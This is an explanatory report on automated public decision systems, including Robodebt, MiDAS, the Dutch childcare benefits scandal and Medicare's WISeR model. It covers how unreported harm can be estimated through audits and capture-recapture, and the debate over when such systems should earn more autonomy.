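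| MiDAS, Michigan | Software could find unemployment claimants guilty of fraud | 85% of the fully automatic findings were wrong | About 44,000 wrong findings, including some with human involvement | October 2013 to mid-2015; a federal lawsuit after 18 months |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | A risk model chose which parents officials would review | Officials violated basic principles of the rule of law | Estimates from over 20,000 to nearly 35,000 parents | Risk model from 2013; national scandal by 2019 |

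Robodebt compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with annual figures from the tax office. Before the scheme, staff usually asked for payslips when the two didn't match. Under Robodebt, the agency asked the recipient to explain the mismatch, and if it got no usable answer, the software spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the second half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The software makes nearly the same mistake as the system that treats Joan's back pay as a month's wage, except that it spreads income out instead of bunching it together.

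A shadow phase would have exposed this quickly. The agency could have taken a few dozen people with irregular work and known payslips, calculated their debts by averaging, and checked the results against the payslips. Instead, it went from doing about 20,000 reviews a year to sending about 20,000 letters a week.

But the main problem was that the government continued despite warnings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The public knew of wrong debts within months of the full launch in September 2016, yet the government kept averaging until just before it conceded a federal court case in November 2019. A test helps only if someone is willing to stop the project when the test fails, as Groot Wassink was.

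### What human involvement did in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency let its MiDAS software make fraud findings by itself. The software looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records, and sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly across a quarter, much as Robodebt did across a year. Claimants who didn't answer a questionnaire in time could be found guilty by default. The penalty could be up to four times the disputed benefits, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

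According to the agency's own review, finished in 2017, the software alone had made about 40,200 fraud findings, and 85% of them were wrong. Staff had played some part in about 22,600 more, and 44% of those were wrong.

Judging by these figures, staff involvement seems to have prevented many errors but left many in place. For every 100 correct findings, there were about 567 wrong ones when the software worked alone and about 79 when staff were involved. If the two groups of cases were otherwise alike, and staff rejected no correct findings, they stopped about 86% of the errors. This is only a rough estimate, because the groups probably differed. But when most of a system's accusations are false, reviewers can stop that large a share of the false ones and still leave nearly as many false accusations as true ones.

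Michigan could also have caught the errors without waiting for complaints, by having an investigator read a random 100 of the proposed fraud findings before any letters went out. With an error rate of 85%, the first ten would almost certainly have shown enough errors to stop the launch.

### Reviewers without reasons in the Netherlands

The childcare benefits scandal is different because the tax authority kept a human check. According to Amnesty International, a model introduced in 2013 scored benefit applications for risk, and counted not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. An official had to review each high-scoring case but wasn't told why the score was high. A reviewer without that information can't check how the model produced the score, and may well assume that a high score means something is wrong.

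Parents the model selected could lose their benefits and face hostile investigations. Under the rules of the time, they could have to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Even a perfectly accurate model would have done great harm under these rules, because the small mistakes it correctly found would still have led to ruinous demands. An agency that measures only how often its flags are correct would miss this harm.

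Amnesty also describes a feedback loop in which the model learned from its own results. If officials investigate foreigners more often, they will find more mistakes by foreigners, and a model trained on those findings will rate foreigners as even riskier. Investigating a random sample of all applicants would break the loop, for the same reason that a lender learns from approving a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

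JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) reports more than 20,000 falsely accused parents over more than a decade, while the Pulitzer Center reports nearly 35,000 over six years. Part of the difference probably comes from victims whom the authorities identified later, and from how each source separates harm caused by the model from harm caused by the tax authority's wider hunt for fraud. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

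### What the courts objected to

None of these cases relied on a simple ban on automated decisions. Australia's government conceded that it had no lawful basis for debts that rested only on averaged income, and the same would have been true if a clerk had calculated them by hand. In Michigan, claimants argued that the state had taken their money without proper notice or a fair chance to respond. The state's supreme court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages, and the state later agreed to pay US$20 million.

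Dutch judges came closest to limiting the technology itself. SyRI was a government system that combined personal data to find people likely to commit welfare or tax fraud. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. According to JUSTICE, the government did not show the court the risk model or its indicators, so nobody outside the government could verify how it worked. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* reports that the court also saw a risk of bias against poor people and immigrants.

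Smart Check avoided SyRI's secrecy. The city used a model that people could inspect, published a description of it, and gave its code to journalists. Outsiders can judge the pilot only because of this openness, which is rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of AI systems that governments use.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally forbids decisions made by a machine alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them if a law authorizes them with suitable safeguards, the person explicitly consents, or a contract requires them. This probably explains why the Algorithm Register states that Smart Check involved "meaningful human intervention" and no automated decision-making.

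A person's signature may not be enough to keep a decision from counting as automated under EU law. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the EU's top court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. An agency whose caseworkers approve nearly everything the system recommends could therefore have a legal problem as well as a safety problem. Measuring how often caseworkers catch planted errors would help the agency find out whether it does.

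### Medicare's WISeR model

The largest recent experiment is the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) launched in six US states on 1 January 2026. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, had rarely required approval before treatment. WISeR covers 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain.

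Private companies review the requests with help from AI. Doctors can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have a company review the claim before Medicare pays. Medicare then follows the company's decision, though patients and doctors can appeal, according to Congress's auditor, GAO (2026).

In principle, WISeR keeps a human check where patients need it most. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a clinician to review every refusal, while approvals don't need one. This makes sense because a wrongful approval mostly costs Medicare money. Doctronic's pharmacists in Utah see only what the system approves, so they can catch wrongful approvals but not wrongful refusals.

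WISeR also uses one form of staging, since it covers only six states and a limited range of services. In April, CMS delayed two of the services, including deep brain stimulation, to allow more time for "operational readiness", according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. But in the six states, the companies' decisions counted from the start.

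At least one company, Ohio's contractor Innovaccer, warned CMS about a month before launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS refused to delay, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until its system was ready. This account comes from about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit and released.

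This emergency plan resembles the stage WISeR should have started with. For the first few months, all six companies could have approved everything while recording what they would have refused. Independent clinicians could then have judged a sample of those refusals. No patient would have waited for an AI's decision, and Medicare would have paid only for treatment it already covered.

### Results so far

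The first months went badly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some as long as 23 days, although the limit was three. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters at all. CMS told Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington state, that its "denial patterns" raised questions. EFF's records show that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months.

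Delay can harm patients even when their treatment is eventually approved. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who drives two and a half hours each way for spinal injections. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval and had to come back about a month later. A survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks.

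These reports contain little information about the AI. Parker Poe (2026), a law firm, notes that CMS's action against Virtix concerned its operations rather than the accuracy of its AI. Hanson adds that the letters don't show whether anyone lost care they needed. A shadow phase might have missed some of the late letters, but a small live launch in one state would probably have revealed most of them.

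The best clue about wrongful refusals comes from Texas, where the contractor approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis summarized by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. If so, 58% of the requests that weren't approved at first (22 of every 38) were approved later. Some of these may have been approved only because the doctor sent missing paperwork, so the 58% isn't an error rate. The analysis also compares the 84% with a national approval rate of 92% in private Medicare plans, but that comparison is weak because WISeR deliberately covers services that officials distrust.

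The companies also have a reason to refuse too many requests, because CMS pays them a share of what their refusals save. CMS replies that it pays nothing for refusals that doctors or patients overturn, pays only once per patient for each service, and cuts the pay of companies with low scores for accuracy and speed. But EFF reports that the cut is only 5–10%. A company that refused 20% more requests than it should and lost 10% of its pay would still earn 8% more than an honest one if nobody overturned the extra refusals. Expelling a company is a stronger threat, but CMS first has to find the wrongful refusals.

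CMS says it audits the companies regularly. In June, Democratic lawmakers were still asking when CMS would publish its audits and the share of refusals overturned (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). The most useful figure would come from independent clinicians judging a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed.

WISeR has begun to relax its checks on doctors with a good record. According to the National Law Review, a doctor can earn a "gold card" exemption with 90% approval on as few as ten requests. Ten requests are very little evidence, since a doctor whose requests deserve approval only 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine of them approved. The risk may be acceptable, because an undeserved exemption mostly costs Medicare money and CMS could withdraw it.

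### Whether WISeR should expand

Before WISeR launched, officials had some evidence that requiring approval in advance need not harm patients. The Federal Register notice (2025) cites an evaluation of an earlier programme for routine ambulance rides, which looked at outcomes including deaths. But WISeR covers different services, uses AI, and pays its reviewers for refusing requests, and the evaluation can't show that those changes are safe.

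The main legal challenge so far concerns procedure. In May, GAO concluded that the notice creating WISeR was a rule that CMS should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The health department had treated the notice as guidance, which it believed did not have to go to Congress. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding, but Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running. Congress will have another chance to stop the programme when that law expires on 11 December 2026.

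If WISeR survives, CMS may add more services. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possibilities. A four-week delay that is bad for someone with chronic back pain could be fatal for someone with a fast-growing tumour. CMS has not yet published evidence that the companies have a good record on back injections, and even a good record there would be weak evidence that they could safely judge cancer treatment.

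## What happens to feedback when affected people cannot report harm?

A harmful decision leads to a usable report only if the affected person notices the harm, links it to the decision, and is able and willing to complain, and someone then records the complaint correctly. An agency that doesn't audit its refusals may therefore take a low number of complaints and appeals as a good sign when harm is going unreported.

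Joan will notice that she can't pay her rent, but she may think the rules exclude her when the system has misread her payslip. If she does suspect a mistake, she needs time, confidence and a working phone number to report it. Even then, the person who answers may log her call as a "query about income rules" rather than a possible error.

Suppose 50% of the people harmed by an agency's decision notice the harm, 40% of those connect it to the decision, 30% of those complain, and the agency records 50% of the complaints correctly. Of 100 people harmed, 50 notice, 20 connect the harm to the decision, and 6 complain. The agency correctly records 3 of those complaints, or 3% of the cases of harm.

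Giving a system more autonomy can make several of the steps between a harm and a report less likely at once. While caseworkers approved every decision, Joan could phone the caseworker named on her letter, who could explain the refusal, spot the lump sum and report the fault. If the system starts sending refusals without a caseworker, the letter may give only a web address. Suppose the chance that someone links the harm to the decision then falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance that they complain falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The agency would then hear about only 1% of the harm. If the added autonomy also doubled the number of harms from 100 to 200, the agency would receive 2 reports.

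Reports have fallen by a third while harm has doubled, so the agency could easily conclude that the step went well. It also has a 13% chance of receiving no reports at all, in which case it could state, as Utah did, that nobody had reported a serious incident.

Reports can also rise for reasons unrelated to harm. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* describes a rise in reports to the European Medicines Agency's database of drug reactions. The increase seems to have come mainly from patients and other non-professionals reporting less serious reactions after a change in the law.

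### Where reports get lost

Even trained staff often fail to recognize harm. The US health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, checked whether hospitals' own systems had captured cases of patient harm that it had identified in an earlier study. Its report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that half were missing. In 46% of the missed cases, staff did not consider the event to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm.

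HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals told outside bodies about only 12 of the 94 harm events they had captured in the sample. They reported 5 of the 15 events that rules required them to report, and voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79. Since hospitals had missed about as many events as they captured, they reported only about 6% of the harm to anyone outside.

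Drug reactions are also underreported. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarizes a 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir, which covered 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions detected had gone unreported.

Many harms from drugs go unreported even when the cause is fairly clear. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away, and doctors know that drugs usually cause it. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes over six years. The national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them. Doctors had probably recognized the problem in most of the unreported cases.

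Even health professionals often lack the time and knowledge to report harm. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, about 45% of health professionals had encountered harm or a similar problem involving a medical device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from different sets of surveys, so the comparison is rough. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* asked physicians why they might not report to the FDA. The most common reasons were not knowing how and not having time, each chosen by 68%, and 55% said they didn't know they should.

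People who claim benefits may not know that an AI system was involved. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), agencies in North Carolina have a duty to tell claimants about their use of AI, but claimants can't enforce it. They can still use the ordinary benefits appeal, though someone who doesn't know that software read her payslip may not think to ask what it read.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined what one city had published about an algorithm. The city passes complaints to the claimant's caseworker, so the claimant may have to complain to the person who made the mistake. A member of a civil society organization who read the city's algorithm register couldn't tell how complaints would work in practice and doubted that complaining would be worth the effort.

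Some people are also much less likely to complain than others with the same problem. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) studied complaints to New York City about missing heat and hot water. Tenants almost certainly notice a cold flat in winter, but among buildings in similar condition, residents' income, household type and command of English all affected how much they complained.

A right of appeal may do little to make benefit recipients trust a system. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and UK. Participants chose between a slower human decision, for example after eight weeks, and a faster AI decision with a 5–30% higher risk of a wrongful refusal. Benefit recipients rejected the AI significantly more often than other participants. Telling some participants that they could appeal to a human administrator raised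 trust only slightly.

The surveys measured attitudes, so they don't show whether distrust makes people complain more or give up sooner. But they do give officials a reason not to interpret silence as satisfaction. People who did not receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when researchers paid them for accurate guesses. The managers who decide whether a complaints process is good enough usually won't receive benefits either, so they may make the same mistake.

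Finally, a report that arrives may be of little use. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports of harm or malfunction linked to 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, though Babic and colleagues rightly warn that the manufacturers of those devices may be the most diligent about reporting.

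The records also omitted where each event happened, so nobody can tell from them whether a device fails mainly at one hospital. Of the records, 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional. The database listed two deaths, but nothing in either report suggested that the device was the cause.

Even a perfectly recorded complaint may help only the person who made it. Joan's caseworker might apologize and pay her, but the system would misread the next lump sum in the same way. The city's documents stated that it did not track error metrics, so staff could have corrected one case after another without seeing a pattern. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports must be combined before anyone can act on them.

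### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

The best data on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans. KFF, a health policy research group, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

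More recent figures cover only the largest insurers. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), they refused 12% of non-urgent requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. But the new rules don't require insurers to publish how many appeals they received, so the 67% is hard to interpret.

The 80.7% reversal rate for appeals in 2024 can't be applied to all refusals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case and a doctor willing to help. The reversed refusals made up 9.3% of all refusals. Suppose every reversed refusal was wrong and every one upheld on appeal was right. The share of wrongful refusals would then be 9.3% if nobody else had been wrongly refused, and 97.8% if everybody who didn't appeal had been. The appeals data can't narrow this range, just as a lender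 can't learn from repayment records whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

A random audit can find harm that affected people cannot report. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Experts on Medicare's rules checked the eligible cases, and physicians read the medical records where necessary. They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

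Insurers had corrected some of these mistakes within three months, but the corrections amounted to only 3% of all refusals and left about three-quarters of the wrongful ones in place. Insurers had reversed every wrongful refusal in the sample that someone had appealed, but most people didn't appeal.

The success rate also depends on who judges the appeals. According to the American Hospital Association, some insurers reversed 14% of the refusals of inpatient rehabilitation that patients appealed, and others up to 86%. An insurer can lower its rate by rejecting more valid appeals, which would make its original decisions look better. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any refusal that the insurer upholds, which may encourage insurers to correct more mistakes themselves.

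A very high reversal rate on appeal is still a useful warning. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* looked at requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed. HHS OIG reasonably worries about the patients who didn't appeal, but it would take an audit to find out how many of them should have been admitted.

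Suppose the system at Joan's agency wrongly refuses 140 of 10,000 claims, correctly refuses 2,910 and wrongly approves 90. If 20 of the wrongly refused people appeal and win, and 5 correctly refused people appeal and lose, 80% of appeals succeed. But only 4.6% of refusals and 2.3% of all decisions are wrong. Nobody appeals the 90 wrongful approvals. If wrongful refusals rose tenfold but the numbers of successful and failed appeals stayed the same, the success rate would still be 80%.

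### When a system learns from complaints

Developers can do further damage if they use complaints to improve the system, because some groups complain less often than others. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 100 people who speak the agency's language fluently and 100 who don't. If one in ten of the fluent speakers complains but only one in fifty of the others, the agency receives 10 complaints from the first group and 2 from the second.

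The developers concentrate on the errors they hear about. If they cut wrongful refusals among fluent speakers from 100 to 20 and change nothing for the others, complaints fall by two-thirds, from 12 to 4, but total wrongful refusals fall by only 40%. The group that complains least now has five-sixths of the remaining errors. Retraining could make matters worse if developers treat every uncontested refusal as correct, because the model would then learn from 98 of that group's 100 wrongful refusals as if they were good decisions.

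*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) found that when conditions were equally bad, New York neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents reported more problems. The study combined 9.6 million residents' reports with about a million city inspections of streets, parks, restaurants and other sites. It left out inspections triggered by complaints, because those would have repeated the bias being measured.

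The researchers then trained a model to predict the inspection results. Its predictions correlated 5.3 times as strongly with the real results when it learned from both reports and inspections as when it learned from reports alone. A fairly small amount of independent checking can therefore greatly improve what an agency learns from complaints. Joan's agency could do the equivalent by adding adjudicated random cases to the training data.

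Developers can also give more weight to complaints from people who rarely complain. *USM* (2024) describes a recommendation system that surveys its users about bad experiences, estimates each user's chance of answering, and gives more weight to answers from users who were less likely to respond. Joan's agency could count each complaint from a fluent speaker as 10 wrongful refusals and each complaint from anyone else as 50, which would correctly give 100 in each group.

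This is harder for an agency than for an app, whose developers know which users ignored the survey. The agency doesn't know which of the people it refused were wronged and stayed silent. The estimate would also be unstable, because one more complaint from the second group would raise it by 50. Weighting also can't represent people who never complain.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how an agency can use complaints to infer a minimum disparity in harm if it assumes a limit on how much reporting differs. Suppose people with irregular pay make up 20% of claimants but 35% of complainants, or 1.75 times their share. If they make at most 1.25 times as many complaints per wrongful refusal as the average claimant, the system must wrongly refuse them at least 1.4 times as often as the average claimant (1.75 divided by 1.25).

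In tests on vaccine and mortgage data, the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the records that had originally revealed the problem. It is good at detecting harm among people who report it, but because it looks for groups with unusually many reports, it will never flag a group that is badly harmed but doesn't report it. Dai and colleagues also note that no one can tell from the reports alone how likely each group is to report.

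A chatbot's feedback button may not reach quieter users. A survey in *Constraining Participation* (2024) suggests that ChatGPT's feedback features may appeal more to people who use it often and already know about AI. An agency that relied on such a button would probably hear least from the people who find the system hardest to use.

### Looking for harm without waiting for a report

A random audit is the most dependable alternative because it covers people who would never complain. A single audited case can also expose a wider fault. While preparing a file for the HHS OIG audit, one insurer discovered that its software had refused a $108 claim because it had chosen the wrong tax number for a provider. The insurer said the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

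But that audit relied mainly on records that insurers supplied, and a file can lack the fact that would have changed the decision. In a full redetermination, an auditor decides the case again from the start and gathers any missing evidence. For Joan, the auditor might have to phone her employer about the lump sum. This costs much more than rereading a file, so an agency might do it for only some of the sampled cases and use those to estimate how many errors file review misses.

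*Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* compared ordinary reports of drug reactions with reactions that researchers had looked for among emergency patients. It concludes that high costs prevent wider use of such active searches.

An agency can also contact a random sample of the people it refused, ask what happened and help them find the right documents, so people don't have to know how to complain. Not everyone will answer, however. Suppose the agency calls 200 people, reaches 120 and finds that it wrongly refused 12 of them. The true share among the 200 could be anywhere from 6%, if it was right about everyone it didn't reach, to 46%, if it was wrong about all of them. People who have lost their home or become seriously ill may be especially hard to reach, so the agency should try other means of contact before relying on the 10% error rate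 among those who answered.

When affected people cannot report harm, record linkage can help find it by checking one set of records against another. US nursing homes must report residents' serious falls, and Medicare publishes quality scores based on those reports, which may give homes a reason not to report. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) describes this incentive and uses hospital bills to find falls that had put residents in hospital. Homes had left out nearly 18,400 of 42,000 such falls in one year, according to the *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025) from LTCCC, an advocacy group for nursing home residents. The share left out ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC.

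Under-reporting of this size can make a bad home look better than a good one. LTCCC (2026) cites an earlier HHS OIG study, which found that home health agencies had failed to report 55% of serious falls accurately.

Joan's agency could use employers' payroll records to look for people it refused whose monthly pay was below the limit. A person should check any mismatch, since Robodebt went badly wrong by treating mismatches as proof. Linking records also finds only what another organization has recorded. The hospital bills could not show a fall that the nursing home treated itself, and payroll records would miss cash wages.

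With test applications, the agency invents claimants, submits their claims through the normal channel and checks the decisions. It can include rare situations, such as a lump sum, and see whether an AI agent asks sensible questions and understands the replies. It could also send in test complaints to measure how often staff record them correctly, which is otherwise hard to find out. But the tests cover only problems that someone thought of, and the agency can't work out the error rate among real claims from an invented mix. It also has to make sure that a test never results in a real payment or prescription.

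Pharmacists and advice services can report problems that individuals wouldn't recognize. Joan sees one refusal, but an adviser who sees five clients refused after lump-sum payments may suspect the system. These reports are especially useful after an autonomy step, because advisers and pharmacists still talk to people when the agency no longer does. Many physicians don't know how to report to the FDA, so advisers and pharmacists need a simple way to report. They also need someone who replies. Their main limitation is that they know only about the people who come to them, and the most isolated claimants may have no adviser.

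### Estimating the harm that nobody reported

When several people can report the same problem, duplicate reports show how readily people report. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used duplicates to study reports of fallen trees, damaged streets and similar problems in New York and Chicago. The first report shows that a problem exists, and later ones show how often people report it. If a city tracks ten fallen trees for five days each after the first report and receives 25 more reports, each tree averages one report every two days. A newly fallen tree will therefore wait about two days, on average, for its first report. Liu and colleagues found that residents of some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as residents of others.

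This works less well for a benefit refusal, because hundreds of people may pass a fallen tree but only Joan receives her letter. An agency can instead compare two separate sources, a method called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch.

Suppose an advice service knows of 40 people whom the agency wrongly refused, the appeals office knows of 50, and 10 people are on both lists. The advice service therefore knows of 20% of the appeals office's cases (10 of 50). If it also knows of 20% of all wrongful refusals, the total is 200 (40 × 50 ÷ 10). The two lists contain 80 different people, so the other 120 would have contacted neither.

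The overlap is only 10, so chance alone makes any total from roughly 130 to 380 plausible. A larger problem is the assumption that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. Someone who speaks little English, has no phone or is too ill to leave home may be unable to use either service.

Suppose the agency has wrongly refused 400 people, and shared barriers mean that half of them can neither reach the advice service nor appeal. Of the other 200, 20% go to the advice service and 25% appeal, and the two are independent. That puts 40 people on the advice list, 50 on the appeals list and 10 on both, as before. The estimate is again 200, but it leaves out the 200 people who face the shared barriers.

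The estimate will also be too low if advisers help their clients to appeal, because more people then appear on both lists. It can be too high if advisers settle problems by phone and their clients never need to appeal, or if a misspelled name hides that two records belong to the same person. Shared barriers are the greater danger after an autonomy step. If the step makes both services harder for some people to reach, the estimate can fall while the harm stays the same. A random audit would still include those people.

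## What should justify each increase in autonomy, and what should reverse it?

Joan's agency can use a random audit to estimate how many people its system wrongly refuses. The agency must still decide how low that number has to be before caseworkers stop checking, and what should make them start again. People who write about this disagree partly about evidence and partly about what counts as a fair comparison.

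### Earning autonomy through a record

*Trust Before Autonomy*, a paper on AI agents that map disasters from satellite images, argues that autonomy "should be earned, not assumed" (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026). Zabolotnii and colleagues take the same view of clinical AI. In both proposals, a system gets more authority only after building up evidence at its current level.

Under this approach, each step affects a limited number of people and produces evidence about whether to take the next one, so nobody has to predict how a system will behave years ahead. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that systems should have to be more reliable as they gain autonomy. It notes that coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because a person reviews the code before it takes effect.

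But the record has to measure the right thing. Angelidis and colleagues reanalysed 12 published benchmark studies of such agents. In one, a system scored 79.7% for completing tasks but only 25.4% for using its tools correctly on the same queries. In another, the model that did best on solvable tasks recognized only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while a less accurate model recognized 90%. These models are old, but the problem could easily affect Joan's agency. A system with an excellent record on readable payslips might still guess when it can't read one.

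If the agency builds the record from complaints instead of a random audit, it could give its system more autonomy while the system is harming people who don't complain, because the record would leave out those errors.

### Putting outcome trials first

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that before AI replaces clinicians, researchers should compare the two in real care and measure patients' health, their experience and any unintended harm. Hospitals spent decades measuring whether staff followed recommended procedures and found that better scores did not always mean better care. Ranji thinks AI evaluation is repeating that mistake.

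In the randomized trial in Kenya that Ranji cites, AI advice improved clinicians' notes. Ranji's claim that it "did not affect" treatment failure is too strong, since the results were compatible with a useful reduction in failures. But Ranji is right that improving a measure of process doesn't necessarily improve outcomes. This also applies to Utah, where the rate at which physicians agree with the system is a measure of process.

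The usual objection to trials is that they take too long. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), a system's code may have changed a dozen times before the results arrive. Experts at a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA* therefore favoured trials built into ordinary care, quick comparisons of different versions, and continuous monitoring.

Monitoring alone can't replace a trial, because patients' health also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, by Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, distinguishes between tracking a model's technical performance, tracking whether its benefit seems to last, and estimating its causal effect. It also specifies which warning signs from monitoring should lead to a formal trial, which is more practical than requiring a new trial for every update.

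### Counting the harm of delay

About 8 million people die each year in low- and middle-income countries from conditions that timely, good care could treat, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still* (2026). Kenya has 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people, so many patients there may not get an X-ray read at all unless AI reads it. The institute argues that governments examine the risks of new tools closely but rarely count the harm of waiting, partly because the public blames them more for harms they visibly cause.

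In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, proposes a legal duty to use AI when it outperforms people and, in some circumstances, a ban on human intervention. She points to aviation rules that let planes fly as little as 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying.

Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reported that they expect AI to be ready to do some medical tasks alone by 2030. According to Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), human review could make results worse as models become more accurate.

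These are serious arguments, but the figure of 8 million deaths overstates what AI could prevent, because many of those patients also lacked drugs, surgery or a nearby hospital. Lobel's example comes from aviation, where instruments can measure a plane's altitude throughout the flight, but no comparable instrument detects a wrongly refused benefit claim.

Advocates of speed partly accept this. The Tony Blair Institute wants independent oversight and monitoring after launch, and its risk ratings account for how likely someone is to detect a problem before it does harm. Lobel lists six points on which to compare people with machines, one of which is how easily others can detect their failures. By these advocates' own standards, the case for speed is weaker when errors are hard to observe.

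### Keeping some decisions human

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) use "fully autonomous" to mean systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They accept systems that leave people some control, so Joan's agency could automate many refusals without building the kind of system they oppose.

In 1980, US computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems. The example supports giving people independent information at least as much as it supports leaving them in charge.

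The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue more broadly, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle and perhaps never will. They also worry that using machines shifts decisions towards whatever is easy to quantify. They write that comparing human with machine decisions is like comparing "apples and oranges, not rotten apples to fresh ones".

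This objection is strongest when even experts can't agree on the right answer. Whether Joan's back pay counts as one month's wage is a question about the rules, but deciding whether to make her repay an old overpayment is partly a question of mercy if she would lose the flat as a result. The agency can test for such disagreement by having two experts judge the same cases separately. If they often disagree despite having all the facts, the agency has no reliable error rate to measure, and even a long record cannot justify automation.

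*The right to human decision* describes three versions of this right: contesting an AI decision before a human reviewer, opting out of AI in advance, and banning machines from certain decisions. Governments including those of China, Canada and the United States have endorsed a right of this kind. Only a ban would keep a decision in human hands however well the AI had performed. The right to contest can coexist with a highly autonomous system, but it mainly helps people who know they have been wronged.

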